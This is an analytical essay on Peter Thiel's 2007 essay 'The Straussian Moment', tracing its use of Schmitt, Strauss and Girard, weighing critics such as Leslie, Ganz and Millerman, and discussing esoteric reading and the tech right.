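# Peter Thiel's "The Straussian Moment" and the Tech Right's Straussianism

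## Thiel and the three thinkers he draws on

The American technology investor Peter Thiel wrote *The Straussian Moment*, a thirty-page essay in political philosophy, for a 2004 conference at Stanford University and published it in 2007. Thiel takes the attacks of September 11, 2001 as evidence that the political thought of the Enlightenment cannot cope with violence, and looks for something better in three twentieth-century writers: the German jurist Carl Schmitt, the German-born political philosopher Leo Strauss and the French literary theorist René Girard. People still read the essay largely because of what Thiel did afterwards. He became a leading figure of the tech right, the technology investors, founders and writers who have allied themselves with the American right since about 2016. Some of them look for hidden messages in texts, a habit they call Straussian. In 2025 and 2026, Thiel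 gave lectures on the Antichrist in which he presented AI regulation as a path to world tyranny. Critics and defenders disagree about how much of this is already in the essay.

Thiel was born in Germany and grew up Evangelical, and according to UnHerd he now calls his religious views "somewhat heterodox". He earned degrees in philosophy and law at Stanford. In 1987 he and a school friend started the Stanford Review, which The New Yorker describes as avowedly conservative at a time when other politically active students were petitioning for divestment from South Africa. He co-founded the payments company PayPal, which eBay bought in 2002, and then ran a hedge fund, Clarium Capital. In 2003 he co-founded Palantir, a data-analysis firm with close ties to American intelligence. The Hoover Institution's *Apocalypse Now* (2024) introduces him as the first outside investor in Facebook. He spoke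 for Donald Trump at the 2016 Republican convention and financed the political career of J.D. Vance, who became vice president in 2025. USC Dornsife puts his fortune at more than $20 billion.

### Girard and the Stanford reading group

Thiel sought Girard out at Stanford after hearing of a professor whose account of the world was, as Thiel later put it, "very much out of temper with the times". In the 1990s he joined a small reading group that Girard led. Another member, Paul Leslie, describes in *From Philosophy to Power* about ten people meeting on campus in a trailer left over from the 1989 earthquake. Robert Hamerton-Kelly, Stanford's campus minister, organised the group, attended every meeting and brought Thiel in.

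Leslie is a hostile source. He argues that Thiel and Vance misuse Girard, and much of his article is guesswork about Thiel's motives. His account of what happened in the trailer is more useful, partly because some of it weakens his case. He remembers Thiel as respectful and fully engaged, and he never doubts that the enthusiasm was sincere. Thiel was still calling himself a "hardcore, unreconstructed Girardian" about thirty years later.

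Girard's theory starts from the claim that people have some appetites by nature but learn their other desires by imitating what others want. He calls this mimetic desire. A child ignores a toy until another child picks it up. Then both want it, and each child's desire convinces the other that the toy is worth having. Adults do the same with jobs, houses and prestige. Because two people often cannot have the same thing, imitation leads to rivalry. As the rivalry intensifies, the rivals also copy each other's hostility, until an outsider can hardly tell them apart.

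In an early society without courts or police, such quarrels could spread to everyone. Girard argues that communities survived through the scapegoat mechanism. Hostility is as contagious as desire, so people come to accuse the same person, and a war of all against all becomes a war of all against one. The group kills or expels the victim, and peace returns. Its members conclude that the victim must have caused the trouble and, since the trouble then ended, must also have had unusual powers. Myths, gods and sacrificial rites come from these two mistakes.

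In the Oedipus myth, for example, a plague strikes Thebes, the city discovers that its king has killed his father and married his mother, and he goes into exile. Girard reads the story as the persecutors' own version of events, in which a frightened city blames one man for its misfortune. He was proud of this reading. Leslie recounts that in a 1983 exchange with the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, Girard snapped that he was the first to see the myth "in terms of victims".

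The Bible, in Girard's view, tells the same kind of story from the victim's side. Joseph's brothers gang up on him, and Genesis says they were wrong. The Gospels describe a crowd uniting against Jesus and insist that he is innocent. Girard holds that this tradition exposed the scapegoat mechanism and, over centuries, undermined it, because people who suspect that the victim is innocent get no lasting peace from the killing. The tradition also fostered a concern for victims, which he came to regard as the one absolute value of the modern world. But it left societies without their old means of containing violence, and people also learn to attack others in the name of victims. "The only way you can be violent is against the violent ones," he told the reading group in February 1993.

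Girard's theory is hard to test. If myths exist to hide a founding murder, then a myth with no murder in it can count as one that hides the murder well, and anthropologists could find little evidence to settle the matter. Girard's admirers tend to defend the theory by pointing to how much it makes sense of, which is weaker support than he claimed for it.

Girard's followers also disagree about how dark his theory is. Girard called mimetic desire an "extreme openness" to others, the source of learning and devotion as well as envy, and he rejected the idea that humans are violent by nature. According to Leslie, Hamerton-Kelly taught a grimmer version, in which imitation leads to violence more or less automatically, and Thiel got his understanding of Girard from Hamerton-Kelly. The claim about Thiel is inferred from his friendship with Hamerton-Kelly. Leslie's tapes of the sessions are unlikely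 to provide much evidence, because he discreetly paused the recorder when Hamerton-Kelly spoke.

### Schmitt, the enemy and the restrainer

Carl Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and used his standing as a jurist to help justify the regime's authoritarian and antisemitic policies. He lost his official posts in 1936, reportedly because others in the party doubted his loyalty, and he never publicly recanted. The magazine Arc reports that Thiel first came to Schmitt's work through the scholarship of Wolfgang Palaver, a theologian of Girard's school who is extremely critical of Schmitt. Palaver thinks Schmitt joined the Nazis to oppose socialism, which he feared would bring about "the satanic unification of the world". That may explain his choice but hardly excuses it, and it shows that fear of world unity can lead someone to support a regime like the Nazis'.

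Political theorists still read Schmitt for his argument in *The Concept of the Political* that politics is defined by the distinction between friend and enemy, as morality is by good and evil and economics by profit and loss. An enemy, for Schmitt, is another group that one's own group might have to fight, whatever their members privately feel about one another. His example, which Thiel repeats, is Oliver Cromwell telling the English that the Spaniard was their "natural enemy". Schmitt thinks trade disputes or religious differences become political when people would kill and die over them.

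If Schmitt is right, a country cannot escape having enemies by announcing that it has none, because others will then decide who its enemies are. Nor can there be a world state in the proper sense, since a government over all humanity would have no enemy, and politics would have ended. One objection is that Schmitt mistakes the emergency for the essence of politics, and that most of what governments do, such as setting a budget, involves opponents who do not intend to kill each other. Schmitt's defenders answer that such ordinary politics is possible only under the protection of a state that can recognise an enemy when one appears.

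Schmitt paired this theory with the theological idea of the *katechon*, Greek for "restrainer". The Second Letter to the Thessalonians warns of a "man of lawlessness", whom Christians since Tertullian have identified with the Antichrist, and adds that something is holding him back for now. The letter doesn't identify this restrainer. Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* explains the *katechon* as that which "delays the manifestation of ultimate evil" and notes that Christian tradition has handled the term with caution.

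Schmitt was less cautious, and thought that one could and must identify the katechon in history as a political power that holds back the end of the world. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* follows his candidates from the Roman Empire through the medieval German emperors to the Third Reich. This idea is linked to his friend-enemy distinction because he expected the Antichrist to unify the world by promising peace and security. On this view, the division of the world into rival states is dangerous but also protects against the Antichrist.

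The biblical text gives no way to recognise the katechon, or restrainer, so believers can assign the role to any strong state. The head of the Russian Orthodox Church has recently assigned it to the Russian Federation. A believer may also choose a power that brings on the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Schmitt called such a power a "hastener against its will", and Thiel borrows the phrase in the essay to describe what he fears Strauss's project could become.

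### Strauss and the Straussians

Strauss grew up in an orthodox Jewish home in rural Germany. In 1932 he reviewed Schmitt's *The Concept of the Political*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leo Strauss*, he argued that Schmitt had remained within the liberalism he attacked, because he could give no reasons for valuing "the political" in the first place. Schmitt said that nobody had understood him so well, and he wrote a letter of recommendation that helped Strauss get a fellowship in France that year. Strauss later moved to England and then to the United States, where he taught at the New School in New York and, from 1949 to 1967, at the University of Chicago.

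Strauss's best-known idea is that many philosophers of the past practised esoteric writing, hiding their real teaching from most readers behind an acceptable surface, the exoteric teaching. He set it out in *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1952). To show how it could work, he imagines a historian under a dictatorship, a trusted member of the only party, who comes to doubt the official history of religion. The historian cannot say so openly, so he publishes a long, loyal book containing three or four sentences so much livelier than the rest that a bright young reader stops and thinks. Strauss assumes that the censor is less intelligent and will not notice them.

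Strauss read the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides this way. On the surface, Maimonides teaches that philosophy and revelation agree, but Strauss argued that a careful reader will notice that Maimonides's arguments point to the opposite conclusion. The most obvious reason to write this way is to avoid persecution. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of Leo Strauss* lists both religious and political persecution among the motives. Strauss also thought that every society rests on some beliefs that do not survive free questioning, so a philosopher who questions them openly can harm society as well as himself.

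Few scholars deny that some authors under threat have written between the lines. The dispute is over how a reader can tell when an author has done so, since a well-hidden message leaves little evidence and a reader who expects one will usually find something. Strauss saw this risk and required an interpreter to start "from an exact consideration of the explicit statements of an author" and to understand the context of a statement perfectly before interpreting it. People who offer the looser readings now called Straussian in everyday speech tend to skip these steps.

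Strauss left no political programme, and most of his books are commentaries on other people's books. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted people to recognise the permanent tensions in society and live with them in moderation, and he favoured neither theocracy nor Schmitt's political theology. The political movements that claim him, or that others trace to him, came later and disagree with each other. The essayist John Ganz, in Unpopular Front's *Thiel, Schmitt and Spengler*, names the two that matter here, the neoconservatives and the Claremont Institute.

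The neoconservatives were the intellectuals and officials who wanted to use American power to spread democracy. Several had studied with Strauss or his pupils, and during the Iraq war critics called him the movement's godfather, although he had died in 1973. Students of Harry Jaffa, himself a student of Strauss, founded the Claremont Institute in California, the home of the "West Coast" Straussians. They treat the Declaration of Independence as a statement of timeless moral truth from which modern American government has fallen away. The institute later became a source of intellectual support for Trump, while many neoconservatives became his bitterest opponents on the right. This split is a reason to doubt claims that a particular policy follows from Strauss. A third, quieter group is made up of professors who simply teach old books. Thiel quotes one of them, Harvey Mansfield of Harvard,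 who says that the Straussians' open agenda is "reading the Great Books for their own sake".

### From conference paper to book chapter

Thiel gave a presentation on Strauss to the reading group in the 1990s. Leslie, who heard it, calls it a dry run for some of the ideas in the essay. If Leslie remembers correctly, the September 11 attacks gave Thiel an occasion to write about ideas he already had.

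The occasion was a small, closed conference at Stanford in 2004 called "Politics and Apocalypse". Thiel organised it with Hamerton-Kelly, invited Girard and paid for all of it. Clarium Capital then helped to fund the proceedings, which Michigan State University Press published in 2007 as *Politics & apocalypse*, edited by Hamerton-Kelly. Thiel's chapter appears alongside one by Girard on the Gospels and myth, one by Palaver on Schmitt, and two that discuss Strauss. The essay was therefore published among specialists in all three of its thinkers, but Thiel had helped to pay for the book, so the essay's inclusion is weak evidence of what independent scholars thought of it.

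Leslie reports that Hamerton-Kelly, the editor, calls Schmitt's definition of politics "marvelously clarifying" in his introduction, because it reveals politics, so defined, to be a form of sacrifice. For anyone who follows Girard, that is a serious objection. It also fits awkwardly with Leslie's picture of Hamerton-Kelly as the man who darkened Thiel's outlook, since here he is the one urging restraint. It is unclear how Girard took the paper. Leslie thinks it would have alarmed him but is not certain that he read it.

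Thiel, or someone helping him, was still working on the essay in March 2007, nearly three years after the conference, so the date of 2004 that people often give it is only partly right. Josué Molina reprints Thiel's notes in his Spanish translation, *El Momento Straussiano*, which gives the original pages as 189 to 218. Two of the notes, for a speech by George W. Bush and a newspaper column that quotes Osama bin Laden, cite web pages consulted on 15 March 2007. Without the paper as Thiel delivered it, there is no way to tell whether he was only checking references or rewriting whole passages. For the friend-enemy distinction he mostly cites Schmitt's own book, but for the Antichrist and the katechon, the part of Schmitt that would matter most to his later lectures, he relies on two studies by the German scholar Heinrich Meier.

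## What the 2007 essay argues

### September 11 and economic theories of politics

Thiel opens with the September 11 attacks and soon turns to foreign aid. After 1945, Western governments sent hundreds of billions of dollars to poor countries through the World Bank and similar bodies, hoping that prosperity would contain violence. Thiel writes that the long-expected blow came instead from upper-middle-class Saudis, often with college degrees. Their leader, Osama bin Laden, had inherited a fortune that Thiel puts at $250 million. In America he "could have been a Rockefeller". Thiel concludes that theories that explain politics by economic motives, including Adam Smith's and Karl Marx's, are incomplete.

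Thiel's premise is that technology now lets "a tiny number of people" do unprecedented damage. If that is true, a theory of human behavior can be right about nearly everyone and still fail to account for the people who matter most. His argument therefore doesn't require most people to resemble bin Laden, which nineteen hijackers could hardly show. He also writes that the attacks "inexorably" required more security and less freedom, including fewer rights for some of the accused. He offers little argument for this, though his later claims about intelligence services depend on it.

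### Locke and the question of human nature

In Thiel's account, an older tradition of Western thought knew about such people. Christians and pagans had different ideas of virtue but agreed that human beings can be dangerous. Europeans then tried to settle their religious disagreements by force, and the Thirty Years' War killed, by some estimates, more than half the population of Germany. The Peace of Westphalia in 1648 left religion to each ruler. Polite people learned not to discuss it, and the philosophers of the Enlightenment stopped asking what human nature is because the question had become too dangerous to debate.

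In Thiel's account, John Locke made this silence about human nature the basis for the United States. Locke held that we know things only by their effects and never by their inner nature, which makes human nature an unknown "X". Since nobody knows what people are for, nobody has the authority to tell them what to want, so everyone gets freedom of religion, speech and trade. Locke could put off questions such as whether the first owner of a fortune had stolen it, because he thought that labour creates most of the value in the world and that old crimes would therefore matter less and less. Thiel offers oil as a counterexample. Most of its value is already in the ground, so whoever seizes the ground gets rich with little labour. Thiel thinks that as many as half of the greatest fortunes of the twentieth century began this way.

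This picture of Locke is largely second-hand. Thiel cites *The City of Man*, by the French philosopher Pierre Manent, for the "X" and most of what follows from it, and he calls Manent a Straussian. He also reads Locke much as Strauss read Maimonides. Locke wrote that Jesus concealed his meaning to stay alive, and Thiel suggests that Locke was just as careful, undermining Christianity while appearing to defend it. Readers who believe Locke's piety was sincere will not accept this reading.

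The American part of the story has a different problem. Later in the essay, Thiel complains that the Constitution blocks action by setting "ambition against ambition". The framers who designed the government that way were plainly still thinking about how dangerous human beings are.

### Schmitt and the cost of fighting

Like the peacemakers of 1648, Schmitt thinks people will never agree about religion or virtue. But he thinks they can't leave the matter alone, because an enemy who still cares about it will force them to take sides. For example, he thinks the countries that outlawed war in the Kellogg Pact of 1928 were deceiving themselves.

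Thiel applies this to the attacks of 2001. He writes that bin Laden could have quoted Pope Urban II's call for the First Crusade almost unchanged, while people in the West preferred to think of police actions against a few criminals. Schmitt would have urged a new crusade. Thiel argues that a side on which everyone values this life above all else will run away and eventually lose, whatever its numbers or weapons.

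Thiel rejects that advice. He writes that if the West could recover its old faith and fight Islam as ferociously as its attackers fight, it would win by giving up everything that distinguishes it from them, because people who choose an enemy "will soon be just like them". This is Girard's theory of rivalry, although Thiel has not yet introduced Girard. On Schmitt's premises, then, the West must "lose the war or lose its identity". The dilemma is weaker than it looks, because it holds only if people who value their lives will risk them for nothing less than a holy cause. Liberal democracies fought the Second World War for years and were still liberal democracies when it ended.

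Leslie nevertheless accuses Thiel of calling for a holy war, and quotes him as labelling Islam "the providential enemy of the West". Thiel wrote those words as part of the supposition that he goes on to reject. Leslie also reads Hamerton-Kelly's introduction to the same volume as a hint that Thiel should tone down his crusade. But the remark Leslie quotes, that Schmitt's definition of politics is sacrificial, is an objection to Schmitt, and Thiel had made a similar one himself.

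Leslie's claim about Thiel's reasons is better supported. Thiel writes that Schmitt's "incredibly drastic solutions" became impossible after 1945 because of nuclear weapons. He doesn't mention the Holocaust, or that Schmitt was a Nazi.

### World unity and the Antichrist

If the West can neither fight on Schmitt's terms nor disarm alone, perhaps everyone could disarm at once. Thiel considers this possibility, which leads him to discuss the Antichrist, the subject of his lectures two decades later.

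Schmitt argues that a world state is impossible because it would have no enemy. Thiel allows one exception, an invasion by aliens. The argument depends on Schmitt's definition of politics, so it shows only that a unified world would not count as political for him, not that nobody could unify it. Thiel recognizes this, writing that there can be no worldwide political entity but that "there is a possibility of a worldwide abandonment of politics".

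To illustrate such a world, Thiel quotes the Hegelian philosopher Alexandre Kojève, who thought that at the end of history people would become animals again and put up buildings as birds build nests. Schmitt's list of what would remain includes economics, law, art and entertainment. Thiel gives examples of the entertainment, with video games replacing wars and amusement-park rides replacing heroic deeds. People would stop fighting because they would no longer ask the questions that divide them.

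Schmitt did not believe that this world would run itself, so he asked who would hold the "frightening power" of an economic and technical organisation covering the whole Earth. In Thiel's account, Schmitt takes his answer from medieval theology. Only the Antichrist could unite the world in this way, and he would do it by promising "peace and security". He would make a counterfeit of God's creation, in which technology seemed to have overcome nature and planning had replaced Providence. The people he deceived would see only the marvellous results, and the harmony would last only briefly before the final catastrophe.

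It is hard to say how much of this Thiel believed at the time. He presents most of it as Schmitt's view, then ends with a warning, apparently in his own voice, that the Antichrist will swindle people out of their souls by making them forget they have any. But he cites a source for that warning too in his notes, and apart from one sentence, he took the whole account of the Antichrist from pages 47 and 48 of Meier's book on Schmitt and Strauss.

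In *Peter Thiel, The Matrix, and Retrofuturism*, the philosopher Thorsten Botz-Bornstein objects that invoking the Antichrist makes the argument "analytically opaque", because it traces a complicated evil to a single hidden culprit. This is a fair criticism of the claim that only the Antichrist could unify the world, which Thiel supports only with tradition. But Schmitt's question about who would hold the power doesn't depend on the Antichrist, and it applies to any global system, including the one Thiel goes on to propose.

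### Strauss and Echelon

Thiel turns to Strauss for a middle course between Schmitt's violence and the Enlightenment's forgetfulness. Strauss agreed with Schmitt that politics has ugly foundations. He noted that Romulus, the legendary founder of Rome, murdered his brother, as did Cain, who founded the first city in history according to Genesis. Strauss seemed to make an exception for America, but a few pages later he suggested that the country owes its greatness partly to "occasional deviation" from its principles.

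Thiel takes from Strauss the claim that ends have a fixed order of rank, while "there are no universally valid rules of action". In a war for survival, a decent society may have to do whatever an unscrupulous enemy forces it to do. Strauss added that similar considerations may apply to "subversive elements" at home, and preferred not to discuss such matters openly.

Thiel then asks what anyone could do with this in America, where checks and balances stop any one ambitious person from rebuilding the old republic. He finds a possible answer in Strauss's remark that even the most just society needs espionage, which is impossible without suspending some rules of natural right. In place of the United Nations, with its "interminable and inconclusive" debates, Thiel proposes Echelon, which he describes as "the secret coordination of the world's intelligence services". He expects it to bring about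 a "truly global *pax Americana*". The name Echelon commonly referred to something narrower, the automated system that the United States and its English-speaking allies used to process intercepted communications.

Just before proposing this, Thiel writes that "there is no disagreement with Tennyson on ends, but only on means". He is referring to his epigraph, from Tennyson's poem "Locksley Hall", in which the speaker foresees a war in the air followed by "the Parliament of man, the Federation of the world", with the Earth asleep under universal law. Thiel therefore accepts the goal of a world at peace under one order, but would use spies instead of a parliament to achieve it.

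This fits badly with his account of the Antichrist, who lures people with worldwide peace and security. It also gives an uncomfortable answer to Schmitt's question, since the power would go to secret services that most people could neither elect nor watch. A defender could reply that a *pax Americana* would still have politics, because one nation would keep the peace and would still have enemies. That difference is real, but it would mean little to people outside America who had to live under the arrangement.

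It is less clear than Thiel's critics suppose whether he is recommending Echelon or describing what a Straussian would recommend. Ganz, in Unpopular Front, reads the passage as endorsing a global espionage network beyond the reach of courts and parliaments. But before the passage, Thiel warns that Strauss's project may hasten the collapse it was meant to prevent, and he opens the next part of the essay with a "nagging suspicion" that the project misses something fundamental.

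But he writes that "we should consider" Echelon, and he never withdraws the suggestion. His closing list of what a statesman must reject includes Schmitt's politics, the Enlightenment and a retreat into Bible study, but not Echelon. Botz-Bornstein complains that Thiel never explains what Strauss's solution is, and Echelon is the closest Thiel comes to offering a concrete one. Thiel had co-founded Palantir in 2003, the year before the conference, so he had a business interest in intelligence work when he wrote the essay. The date doesn't show whether his philosophy led to the company or the reverse.

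### Girard and the close case

If Girard is right, Strauss's caution can't work for long. Thiel uses the scapegoat mechanism to dismiss the social contract, arguing that people in the middle of a war of all against all never stopped to agree on one. He adds that the old restraints on violence are failing at a time when countries may seek nuclear weapons for the prestige of having what others have. Thiel thinks neither liberals nor conservatives understand this. He defines a liberal as someone who knows nothing of the past and so believes that people are naturally good, and a conservative as someone who knows nothing of the future and so trusts the nation-state to contain violence.

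Strauss and Girard disagree about how long the truth can stay hidden. According to Thiel, Strauss would expect most people never to believe anything so shocking, so a few philosophers could keep it to themselves. Thiel sides with Girard, who thinks everyone will learn it from events.

In The European Conservative, Michael Millerman answers on Strauss's behalf that the gap between the wise and everyone else doesn't close with time, because human nature does not change. Thiel also writes that the Christian statesman, "unlike Strauss", knows that the modern age will not be permanent, but Millerman correctly points out that Strauss never argued that it would be. Neither Millerman nor Thiel offers much evidence on whether the gap will close, and Thiel's confidence comes from the Christian belief that "one day all will be revealed".

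Thiel addresses his practical advice to a "Christian statesman or stateswoman", who must find the right mixture of violence and peace and "would be wise, in every close case, to side with peace". He admits that he has no formula for deciding which cases are close. The advice therefore helps only a ruler who finds the arguments for force and restraint nearly equal, and a ruler who wants a war will rarely see the case that way. It also does not help a ruler who faces what looks like a clear emergency, which is where Strauss allowed his exceptions.

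Thiel's reason for this advice is that every injustice will come to light and those responsible will answer for it. If this is true, it also means that nobody can govern by relying on secrecy. Thiel does not draw this conclusion, which applies to intelligence services as much as to philosophers.

### Does Thiel misread his sources?

Leslie argues that Thiel makes Girard's view of human nature too dark, but concedes that Thiel's summary of the theory is largely accurate. The problem is more lopsided emphasis than inaccuracy. Girard called the capacity for imitation "intrinsically good" and traced heroism and devotion to it, as well as rivalry. Thiel does write that humanity would not exist without imitation and that there is nothing wrong with it as such. But after a few lines on how children learn language, he writes almost entirely about rivalry and leaves out heroism and devotion.

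One of Leslie's examples undermines his argument. He says Thiel takes out of context Girard's remark about the future of "the question of man", which in Girard's book concerns what separates humans from other species. In Thiel's essay, the quotation leads directly into a discussion of Darwin, Aristotle and the human gift for imitation, which is the same subject.

Thiel places the line "the enemy is our own question as a figure" among his quotations from Schmitt, but Leslie also points out that it comes from Schmitt's friend, the poet Theodor Däubler. Meier, from whose book Thiel took the line, reads it as an invitation to self-examination, since people learn who they are from those who call them into question. Leslie thinks Thiel turned it into a call to confront outsiders.

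This is only half convincing. Thiel introduces the line by saying that the enemy makes "us" face basic questions about human nature again, and in much of the essay he uses bin Laden to ask what the West has forgotten about itself. He doesn't examine his own motives, though, and that seems to be the omission that matters most to Leslie, who knew him.

Leslie's strongest evidence is about politics. After September 11, Girard told Le Monde that the world needed "a more reasonable, renewed ideology of liberalism and progress", whereas Thiel writes that there can be "no real accommodation with the Enlightenment". Leslie also notes that Thiel switches from "For Girard" to "From a Girardian perspective" just as he turns to current politics, so a reader can easily mistake Thiel's opinions for his teacher's.

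Thiel writes that there can be no return to Schmitt's "robust conception of the political", but it is hard to decide how much weight to give this explicit rejection. Leslie considers it nominal because Thiel spends so long on Schmitt's ideas, but discussing ideas at length is weak evidence of agreeing with them. Ganz's reading in Unpopular Front fits the text better. He finds Thiel cautious about Schmitt, but thinks Thiel would still rather live in Schmitt's world of conflict than in one of entertainment and administration. Thiel rejects the crusade but keeps much of Schmitt's contempt for people who think they have no enemies.

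### The 2019 interview

In September 2019 the interviewer Peter Robinson asked Thiel about the essay. Thiel replied that people now put their faith in willpower, have lost confidence in the intellect, and have abandoned the question of human nature (Hoover Institution, *Peter Thiel On "The Straussian Moment"*, 2019). He dated the change to 1969, when Woodstock followed the moon landing by three weeks and the culture turned towards yoga and psychological retreat.

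In *Peter Thiel*, a set of notes that sometimes paraphrases him, Perell records Thiel repeating that the Enlightenment "always white-washes violence" and calling the social contract perhaps its "central lie". Thiel also said that people are excited about artificial intelligence because they no longer trust human reason and want machines to do the thinking.

Thiel had a new example of people who refused to follow the course that Western theories predicted for them. He said China's leaders had studied the collapse of communism in 1989 to make sure it would not happen to them. According to the Hoover Institution, he ended by saying that nothing about history is automatic or deterministic. That is hard to reconcile with the essay, where he sided with Girard on a revelation that nobody can reverse.

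## How the tech right uses Strauss and esoteric reading

### Caesarism in German

Thiel ends his account of Strauss with the last lines of *The Decline of the West*, by the German writer Oswald Spengler, which he quotes at length in German without translating them. "For the Straussian," Thiel writes, there can be no fundamental disagreement with this "call for action". Spengler writes that money is celebrating its final victories while its heir, Caesarism, "quietly and inexorably approaches", and that people born at such a time have "only the freedom to do what is necessary or to do nothing". He ends with a Latin line from the Stoic philosopher Seneca, which means that the fates lead the willing and drag the unwilling.

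Caesarism was Spengler's name for the rule of strong men that he expected to replace democracy. In Unpopular Front, Ganz explains that Spengler saw democracy as the age of money, which force would eventually defeat. Spengler at first welcomed Mussolini and Hitler as the fulfilment of his prophecy, but later found the Nazis too crude. If Thiel was endorsing this passage, he was welcoming the end of American democracy.

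Leslie thinks Spengler's lines are the real conclusion of the essay, and that the closing advice to side with peace in every close case is a decoy. He finds that advice far too mild for someone who has spent two dozen pages attacking moderation and debate. He also points out that Thiel explains esoteric writing earlier in the same part of the essay, and mentions Strauss's imaginary historian, who hides his message in "three or four sentences"; the Spengler quotation is four sentences long.

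The best evidence for this reading would be a footnote described in Liberties' *Our Straussian Techocracy* (2026), in which Thiel translates the passage into English but replaces the words about Caesarism with an ellipsis. That description remains unconfirmed. Molina's Spanish edition reprints Thiel's notes, and the note at this point gives only the page numbers of a German edition. But Molina had little reason to keep an English translation in the note, because he put a published Spanish one in the main text.

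Even with such a footnote, this would be a strange way to hide something. The word *Cäsarismus* is in the main text, where a reader with no German can guess what it means, and Thiel names the book and calls its ending dramatic. His first audience was a group of scholars of Schmitt, Strauss and Girard, many of whom could probably read German. He also leaves shorter Latin and French phrases untranslated, so he may have used the German only to show off.

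Strauss's own work gives Leslie's reading some support. In a reply to critics of his book *On Tyranny*, Strauss wrote that the difference between a legitimate Caesar and a tyrant is too subtle for ordinary politics, and that the people do better to treat any would-be Caesar as a would-be tyrant. A Straussian who favoured Caesarism would therefore have a reason to keep quiet about it. Thiel also quotes Strauss on how a writer can state dangerous truths openly through "some disreputable character", a role that would suit Spengler, whom many Nazis admired.

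But Thiel says many damaging things openly. He writes that some of the accused must have fewer rights, and he proposes that secret services do the work of the United Nations. Just before quoting Spengler, he dismisses people who object to a politics outside the checks and balances "described in high school textbooks". Leslie himself says that in this essay Thiel "put many cards on the table". It is hard to see why Thiel would hide this view after stating those.

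The plain reading explains more of the text. Thiel describes esoteric writing openly, as Strauss's idea, and then argues that it will stop working. Immediately after quoting Spengler, he introduces Girard, who expects a day "when there is no esoteric knowledge left". Someone who believed that would have little reason to hide a message. Ganz writes that Thiel identifies with Spengler's call "as a Straussian", but Thiel wrote "for the Straussian", which describes a position he goes on to criticise. The ending is also less mild than Leslie suggests, since Thiel's last sentence offers the world a choice between "the limitless violence of runaway mimesis" and the kingdom of God.

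The passage is still troubling, because Thiel says in English that Straussian politics leads to Spengler's conclusion, and a line later he calls the Straussian project inspiring. He has also stated his doubts about democracy openly. Liberties points to a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute in which he complained of an "unthinking demos" and described "a deadly race between politics and technology".

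### Why Millerman prefers Strauss

Millerman instead objects that the passage gets Strauss wrong. In The European Conservative he calls Strauss and Spengler "poles apart". Spengler's finale is about destiny, historical necessity and the fates. Strauss followed the Greek philosophers, who allowed for chance in politics but not for fate. Spengler also writes there of blood and the will to power, and leaves out the search for wisdom, which mattered most to Strauss.

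This is part of a larger defence of Strauss. Millerman asks why Thiel, the best-known Girardian alive, did not call his essay "The Girardian Moment", since Girard wins the argument in it. He answers that politics allows only a Straussian moment, because he does not expect most people ever to learn the truth about violence.

He illustrates this with Plato's allegory of the cave. Prisoners in a cave see only shadows cast by a fire and take them for reality. One may climb out and learn to see by sunlight, but when he returns, the cave still holds people who prefer the shadows. Individuals can therefore make progress that a whole society cannot. A ruler will always govern people who do not know the truth about politics, and can restrain their violence but never end it.

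On this view, a ruler can still use Girard's ideas. Millerman thinks a Straussian would take Girard's warning about rivalry seriously, and might find his Christianity useful when it seemed prudent to bring Christian language back into politics, but would not expect the final revelation. Strauss's picture of politics was calmer than Girard's or Schmitt's. Millerman quotes Strauss's remark that "most of the time the city is at peace", when it can practise moderation.

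A simpler explanation for the title, however, is that Thiel seems to have expected the moment to pass. He writes that if Girard is even partly right, "the Straussian moment of triumph may prove to be brief indeed".

Millerman's main argument rests on the premise that human nature does not change, which Girard could accept. People can learn that the victims of mobs are often innocent without becoming less envious or violent. Thiel expects that knowledge to make the old kind of politics impossible, which is a claim about history that an appeal to Plato's cave cannot settle.

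### Can an esoteric reading be wrong?

Millerman thinks Thiel made a mistake about Strauss. A reader looking for a hidden message could answer that Thiel knows Strauss too well to make it by accident, so he must have meant it as a signal. Strauss himself took this possibility seriously with other writers. Mansfield recalls in the Claremont Review of Books (2023) that Strauss checked an author's references like any good scholar but did not assume that the faults he found were "due solely to accident or sleepiness". Millerman comes close to this argument when he says that Thiel "must know" he was bending the truth about Strauss's view of the modern age.

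If a text's mistakes can be evidence for an esoteric reading, it is hard to say what could count against one. *What was Leo Strauss up to?*, a 2003 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that with a few evasions and meaningful silences a reader can prove "pretty well whatever you want to prove about authorial intentions". Its evidence is that Plato and Aristotle sound a lot like Strauss in his readings of them. Liberties makes the same objection and adds that the method protects Straussians from criticism of their own books, because they can always say that the critic missed the real meaning.

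Crooked Timber's *Leo Strauss and Mother Night* suggests that the esoteric method may harm writers more than readers. A writer whose audiences want to hear opposite things will be tempted to satisfy both. This worry fits the tech right well, since someone like Thiel addresses investors, Christian scholars and Republican politicians, who don't all want to hear the same thing.

Strauss's defenders reply that bad esoteric readings do not show that nobody wrote esoterically. Many past philosophers risked prison or death for their opinions. The political theorist Arthur Melzer made the fullest case in *Philosophy Between the Lines* (2014), for which he collected statements by writers from antiquity to the nineteenth century that philosophers hid their views. These statements are good evidence that Strauss did not invent the practice, but they cannot show what a particular author was hiding.

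For that, Strauss relied on his rule that interpreters must begin with what an author explicitly says. The rule excludes the laziest readings, but it doesn't limit how far interpreters may go from there. Strauss's admirers notice this problem when others look for hidden meanings in his own work. William Altman reads him as a secret enemy of liberal democracy. A defence of Strauss published by the Hoover Institution objects that Altman's case persuades only readers who already suspect this, and that for Altman, Strauss "must be guilty until proven innocent". Leslie's reading of Thiel is open to the same objection.

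A hidden meaning is more plausible when the author had something to fear and when there is other evidence that he held the hidden view. Thiel's later statements about democracy are some evidence that he held it, but there is little evidence that he had much to fear. In 2004 he was rich and was speaking at a small conference that he had paid for. The danger he mentions in the essay is that even America has "politically incorrect taboos", and breaking those could damage his reputation somewhat but not endanger his life.

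### Who really draws on Strauss

The tech right is concerned with this milder danger. Liberties describes Thiel, Elon Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen as men who believe they see through conventional opinion and that society punishes anyone who says what he sees. Strauss offers such people a flattering comparison, since his books describe great philosophers who had to hide their opinions. But a writer can share this attitude without having taken anything from Strauss.

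*The Technological Republic* (2025), by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, and Nicholas Zamiska, another Palantir executive, is a good example. They argue that software engineers have wasted their talents on apps for shopping and social media, and should work with the government on weapons and security as scientists did during the Cold War. They blame the waste partly on a culture in which people are so anxious to be tolerant that they no longer dare to commit to any shared belief.

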